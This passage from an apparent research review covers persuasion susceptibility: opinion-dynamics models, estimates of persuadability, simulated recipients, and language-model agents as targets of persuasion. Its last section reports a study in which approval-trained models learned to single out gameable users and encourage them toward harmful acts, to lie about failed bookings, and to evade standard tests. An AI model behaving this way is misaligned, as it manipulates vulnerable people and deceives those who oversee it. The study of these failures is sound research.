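| Round | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Eventually | 0.47 | 0.73 |

They agree briefly after the first round, but their starting opinions then pull them apart again. They still disagree at the end, though less than when they began.

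The rule makes two assumptions that experiments can check. The first is that nobody moves away from a message, since the new opinion always lies between the agent's starting opinion and the opinions it hears. Coppock found no backlash, which fits this assumption. The second is that people move further when they disagree more. With an s of 0.5 and a source at 1.0, an agent who starts at 0.2 moves by 0.4, but one who starts at 0.8 moves by only 0.1. In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, however, the article moved Republicans about twice as far as Democrats, although Republicans probably started closer to its position. A modeller could match this result by giving Democrats a lower s for that article, but s would then no longer describe a general trait.

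### Shifting opinion by changing susceptibility

In *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) asked how far someone could shift a group's total opinion by changing only how susceptible its members are to persuasion. A campaigner would normally try to change people's opinions directly.

The problem is easy to solve if susceptibility can take any value from 0 to 1. The total of everyone's opinions is highest when the person with the highest opinion is completely stubborn and everyone else is completely compliant, because the whole group then ends up with that person's opinion. The problem is harder when each person's susceptibility can vary only within limits.

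In one of Abebe and colleagues' examples, everyone else in a network listens to the person at its centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager favours a four-day week (1.0) and ten employees oppose it (0). The employees listen only to the manager, with an s of 0.9. The manager listens to all ten equally, with an s of 0.999.

| Change | Manager's final opinion | Total of all 11 opinions |
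|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One employee starts at 1.0 instead of 0 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| The manager's s falls from 0.999 to 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Making the manager stubborn achieves far more than converting an employee. But if the manager also opposed the four-day week, nobody would hold the opinion the campaigner wanted to spread, so changing people's susceptibility would achieve nothing. Converting a stubborn manager would then be the best strategy.

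The 2018 paper included an incorrect proof that the problem was convex, meaning roughly that it had a bowl shape, which would make the best solution easy to find. Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*, showed that the problem isn't convex in general, but that a solution which no single change can improve is still the best one overall. A computer can therefore adjust one person at a time until no change helps. To raise the total, it makes people as stubborn as possible if their starting opinion is higher than the one they would settle at, and as open as possible if it is lower. Abebe and colleagues solved the problem this way for a network of about 65 million people. If a campaigner can change only a limited number of people, the problem is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method that solves every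 case.

These calculations used the structure of real social networks but random opinions and susceptibilities, so they don't show that anyone could shift a real population this way. Susceptibility is also hard to change. Abebe and colleagues suggest using official sources with people who are receptive to authority, but that would make them easier to persuade only with messages from those sources, which is an effect of fit rather than a change in how they respond to messages in general.

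### What one number leaves out

A single s is close to the person term in the four-part sum of average, person, message and fit. It can't represent someone who responds to a leaflet about saving money but ignores one about the climate. A modeller could give each agent a separate s for each kind of message, but would then have to estimate many more numbers.

Susceptibility also depends on the topic, partly because people know more about some topics, such as their profession, than about others, such as a tram line. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) models this explicitly. Its agents update their beliefs by weighing evidence, and each step is a Friedkin–Johnsen update. An agent's susceptibility is the weight of the new evidence divided by the total weight of evidence it holds afterwards. Ignoring the pull back to the starting opinion, suppose an agent's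 belief of 0.2 rests on evidence with a weight of 9, and a message with a weight of 1 argues entirely in favour. The agent's susceptibility is 1/10, so it moves to 0.28. If the same belief rested on evidence with a weight of only 1, its susceptibility would be 1/2 and it would move to 0.6.

A single number also merges McGuire's two stages, taking a message in and accepting it. Two agents can both have an s of 0.2 if one notices 25% of messages and accepts 80% of those, while the other notices 80% and accepts 25% of those. If a campaigner makes the message impossible to miss, the first agent's s rises to 0.8 and the second's to only 0.25.

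### Estimating persuadability from a few conversations

Even if a model has only one number per person, that number has to be estimated. In an invented example, conversations with a chatbot move people by 4 points on average, after subtracting the change in a control group. One participant moves by 16 points. Because of regression to the mean, the best estimate for that participant's next conversation is below 16 points.

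A better prediction shrinks the person's result towards the average:

prediction = average + stable share × (person's shift − average)

The stable share is the proportion of the variation in shifts that comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from noise and fit. If this share is a quarter, the prediction is 4 + 0.25 × (16 − 4) = 7 points. A quarter is plausible, since responses to any two articles in Janis and Field's test correlated at about .30.

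An estimate based on more conversations needs less shrinkage. The table shows the prediction for someone who has moved by an average of 16 points over several conversations on different topics.

| Conversations | Weight on the person's own average | Predicted next shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | 7.0 |
| 3 | .50 | 10.0 |
| 10 | .77 | 13.2 |
| 30 | .91 | 14.9 |

After one conversation, the prediction is still very uncertain. If single shifts have a standard deviation of 12 points and follow a bell curve, the person's true average response probably lies between −3 and 17 points. The standard deviation of the error in predicting their next shift is 11.6 points, hardly better than the 12 points for someone the researcher knows nothing about.

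The prediction should also depend on the topic of the next conversation. Suppose 10% of the variation comes from people's general persuadability and another 30% from how persuadable each person is on a particular topic. If the average shift is 4 points, someone who moved by 16 points on pensions should move by 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.8 points in another conversation about pensions, but by only 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.2 points in one about tram lines. To estimate the two shares, researchers need people who have had several conversations on each of several topics. The same method works for kinds of message, and persuasion profiling uses a version of it by starting each new customer at the average.

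Shrunken estimates vary less than the true values, as in the reanalysis of adolescents' social media use, so a simulated population built from them would be too uniform. In this example, people's true average responses have a standard deviation of 6 points, while the predictions based on one conversation have a standard deviation of 3. A modeller can instead draw the agents' values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.

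### A simulated recipient with linked beliefs

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's views as a network of beliefs instead of a single opinion. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to agree that "Social media are making people stupid." A persuader can therefore change someone's opinion of that statement by arguing about the effect of short videos.

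Moore and colleagues built a network for each of 27 propositions. One language model suggested four related beliefs and the links between them, and another estimated how likely each combination of beliefs was. After the researchers removed unsupported links, the networks averaged 3.45 related beliefs. The links come from language models' associations rather than a survey, so they may not match how people connect these beliefs.

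#### How the simulator processes a message

A language model first splits each message into separate claims. It rates how far each claim supports the persuader's position, how relevant it is to each belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. The simulator then updates the network one claim at a time:

force = strength / 3 × relevance

direction = 2 × (support − 0.5)

likelihood ratio = 1 + force × direction

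Support and relevance run from 0 to 1. The last formula applies to claims that help the persuader's position, and a similar one lowers the odds when a claim counts against it.

Suppose the persuader claims that people who watch short videos find it harder to finish a book. The claim has a strength of 2, a relevance of 0.9 to the belief about attention spans, and a support rating of 0.9. Its force is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, its direction is 0.8, and the likelihood ratio is 1.48. If the recipient was 50% sure that short videos reduce attention spans, the odds rise from 1 to 1.48, a probability of about 60%.

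The change then spreads through the network. For example, the recipient might be 80% sure that social media make people stupid if short videos reduce attention spans, and 40% sure if they don't. Agreement that social media make people stupid would then rise from 60% to about 64%. Finally, a language model writes a reply that reflects the updated beliefs.

Moore and colleagues made each simulated person susceptible to either logic, emotion or authority, so the same claim can persuade one person but not another. The model represents both a claim's topic and how well the claim fits the recipient. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out trust between people, threats to their identity, and persuasion by cues that need little thought.

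#### Two clusters of people

Moore and colleagues studied how people's beliefs change during a conversation by having 84 people discuss the proposition about social media with GPT-5. The model argued against the proposition if a participant first rated their agreement above 50 out of 100, and for it otherwise. Participants rated their agreement again after each of the model's four messages.

The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to divide the participants into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved an average of 4 points towards GPT-5's position. The 40 in the other moved an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back.

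The algorithm was set to find two groups and would have done so even if people varied smoothly, so the split is not evidence that about half of people are persuadable and half are not. People who initially agreed more strongly with the proposition were more likely to be in the group that moved further, perhaps partly because they had more room to move. GPT-5 could lower a rating of 95 by up to 95 points, but a rating of 55 by at most 55.

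Each person also had only one conversation, and everyone in this part of the study discussed the same proposition. Someone who moved by 44 points might be persuadable in general or only about social media. Giving each person a different topic wouldn't solve this, because a large shift could then mean either that the person was persuadable or that most people are easy to persuade on that topic. Researchers would need to have the same people discuss several topics, as Janis and Field did with their articles.

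#### How human the simulator is

Moore and colleagues compared their simulator with two simpler ones: a language model instructed to play the recipient, and the same kind of model with the belief network described in its instructions. The table shows four tests, with changes in belief given in points out of 100.

| Recipient | Human-likeness score | Error in matching people's beliefs | Extra movement after bare repetition | Gap between arguing for and against |
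|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.0 | 15.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Belief network | 81.3 | 14.3 | −6.9 | 7.7 |
| Prompted model | 64.7 | 14.5 | +7.6 | 15.4 |
| Prompted model with network description | 64.2 | 14.5 | +9.8 | 23.6 |

GPT-5.4 scored human-likeness from 50 conversations of each type and the accompanying changes in belief. The belief network's score is close to the human score, but both are a language model's ratings of how human the conversations look.

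The second test is closer to a simulator's purpose. Moore and colleagues gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real participants and checked how well the results matched those of people with similar starting beliefs. The figure for humans shows how well one person's results matched another's. The three simulators differed by only about a quarter of a point, and they treat this as a pilot result. The belief network produced more convincing conversations but did not predict people's beliefs much better.

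The last two tests revealed clearer faults in the prompted models. A persuader that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" moved them more than GPT-5's arguments did. They were also much easier to persuade in one direction than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, arguments in favour raised the agreement of the model with the network description from 1% to 93%, but when its agreement started at 99%, arguments against did not lower it.

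Such faults matter to anyone who uses simulated people to choose a persuader. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the crude one came second against the prompted model, first against the model with the network description, and last against the belief network. Training a chatbot on the wrong simulator could teach it to repeat itself. The belief network's ranking is more plausible, but the researchers did not check it by testing the six persuaders on people.

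### AI agents as recipients

AI systems can be the actual recipients of persuasion too, for example when an agent reads a misleading web page or negotiates with another agent. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, measured their susceptibility by having language models argue with each other. The recipient rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The researchers then divided any increase by the largest increase possible:

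normalised change = (final rating − first rating) / (5 − first rating)

Each change is divided by the largest change possible in that direction, so a model that goes from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, while one that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1. This corrects for the limited room at the top of the scale, but it also means a one-point change can count for more than a two-point change. A model's susceptibility is its average score over many claims and persuaders.

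How easily the models were persuaded depended heavily on the situation. GPT-4o was relatively hard to persuade about matters of opinion with a single argument, but in longer conversations it was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When the persuaders argued for false factual claims, both GPT models were much more resistant than the other models. A single susceptibility score would therefore be misleading even for these AI models, which are now old.

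Features of a message that have little to do with its quality can also persuade a model. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to change each other's answers, and varied what accompanied each persuasive message.

| Material added to the message | Share of recipients who adopted the persuader's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
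| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Reasoning made the persuader's case more convincing, but padding helped almost as much and repetition helped more. The content still mattered, since reasoning that didn't fit the case made it less convincing (last row). Like the results for the crude persuader in Moore and colleagues' tests, these results are a reason not to assume that what persuades a language model will persuade a person.

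#### The need for a baseline

Language models, like people, may change their answers without being persuaded. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two positions on a controversial topic, tried to change their choice, asked again, and then asked a final time after eight unrelated questions. They defined susceptibility as the share of trials in which the model switched sides and stayed there. The table compares two persuasion tactics with a baseline that used none.

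| Model | No tactic | Appeal to authority | Appeal to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 32.7% | 43.9% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 75.0% | 80.6% |

By this definition, Llama is the most susceptible of the three. But it switched even more often when the researchers used no tactic, so its high score isn't evidence that the tactics worked. The tactics increased switching most in GPT-4.1 nano, by about 17 or 18 percentage points. Measuring susceptibility in AI agents requires a control group for the same reason it does in people.

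#### Whether one number describes AI agents

Some groups of AI agents behave much like the agents in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) put five copies of a language model with different starting opinions into discussions, and found that Friedkin and Johnsen's rule described most models' opinions well, with Mistral Large the main exception. The rule fit partly because the instructions reminded the agents of their initial beliefs and allowed them to take these into account.

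Other results show effects that the rule misses. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found biases that didn't depend on the agents' starting opinions. A group with such a bias could drift towards one side of an issue even if its members began on the other. Putting opinions into words can also introduce errors. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, four models each distorted the opinions they passed on in a different way, and Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards. A researcher who saw only the final opinions might mistake such a shift for persuasion.

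#### Susceptibility and later behaviour

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion affects what an agent does next. After a conversation about a controversial topic such as climate geoengineering, the agent had to write a program or research an unrelated question, such as how to help a friend quit smoking. For comparison, other agents had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns, or no conversation at all.

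| Earlier conversation | Time on web research | Time on coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Neutral | 61 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Persuasive | 96 seconds | 25 seconds |

Agents spent 56% longer on web research after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one, and half as long writing code. But on both tasks, their times after a persuasive conversation were closer to those of agents that had no conversation, so the neutral conversation may have caused much of the difference. Agents also did more web research after a persuasive conversation whether or not it changed their stated position.

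The agents' susceptibility did not reliably predict how much their behaviour changed. Jeong and colleagues compared combinations of persuasion tactics and personalities assigned through instructions. Combinations that produced more lasting changes of opinion did not consistently produce larger changes on any measure of coding or research (p-values from 0.083 to 0.854). The agents' behaviour varied widely between runs, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

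The result also concerns only unrelated tasks. Changing an agent's mind about geoengineering gives it no obvious reason to research smoking differently. When Bozdag and colleagues asked models to make choices about claims the models had just discussed, the choices matched the models' stated opinions more than 90% of the time in most settings. A susceptibility score may therefore help predict how an agent will act on the topic of a conversation, but developers shouldn't use it to predict side effects on other work.

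### When training finds the susceptible users

Differences in susceptibility can affect a chatbot's behaviour even if nobody sets out to exploit them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval ratings from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings that many chatbots collect. In one experiment, the model played a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The researchers called this minority "gameable" and gave them backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

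Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart gets all 100. Training for approval therefore rewards the model for finding the susceptible minority, just as it would reward harmless personalisation.

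An average across all users would hardly reveal the problem. If the model encouraged harmful behaviour in 90% of its conversations with the 2% of users who are gameable, and never with anyone else, the overall rate would be 1.8%. A model that occasionally gave bad advice to everyone could have the same rate, but the risk to a gameable user would be 50 times lower. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original.

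Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it could improve scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. But in a separate experiment, where a chatbot's attempts to book travel failed, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that it had succeeded, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

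These users were simulated, partly for ethical reasons, and their backgrounds may have made them easier to recognise than susceptible people would be. But the behaviour also appeared when the backgrounds did not explicitly describe the users as gullible. Developers can check for it by giving a chatbot the same conversation twice and changing only the details that suggest how susceptible the user is. When Williams and colleagues made such comparisons, the model encouraged the gameable version of a user and gave the other version sound advice.
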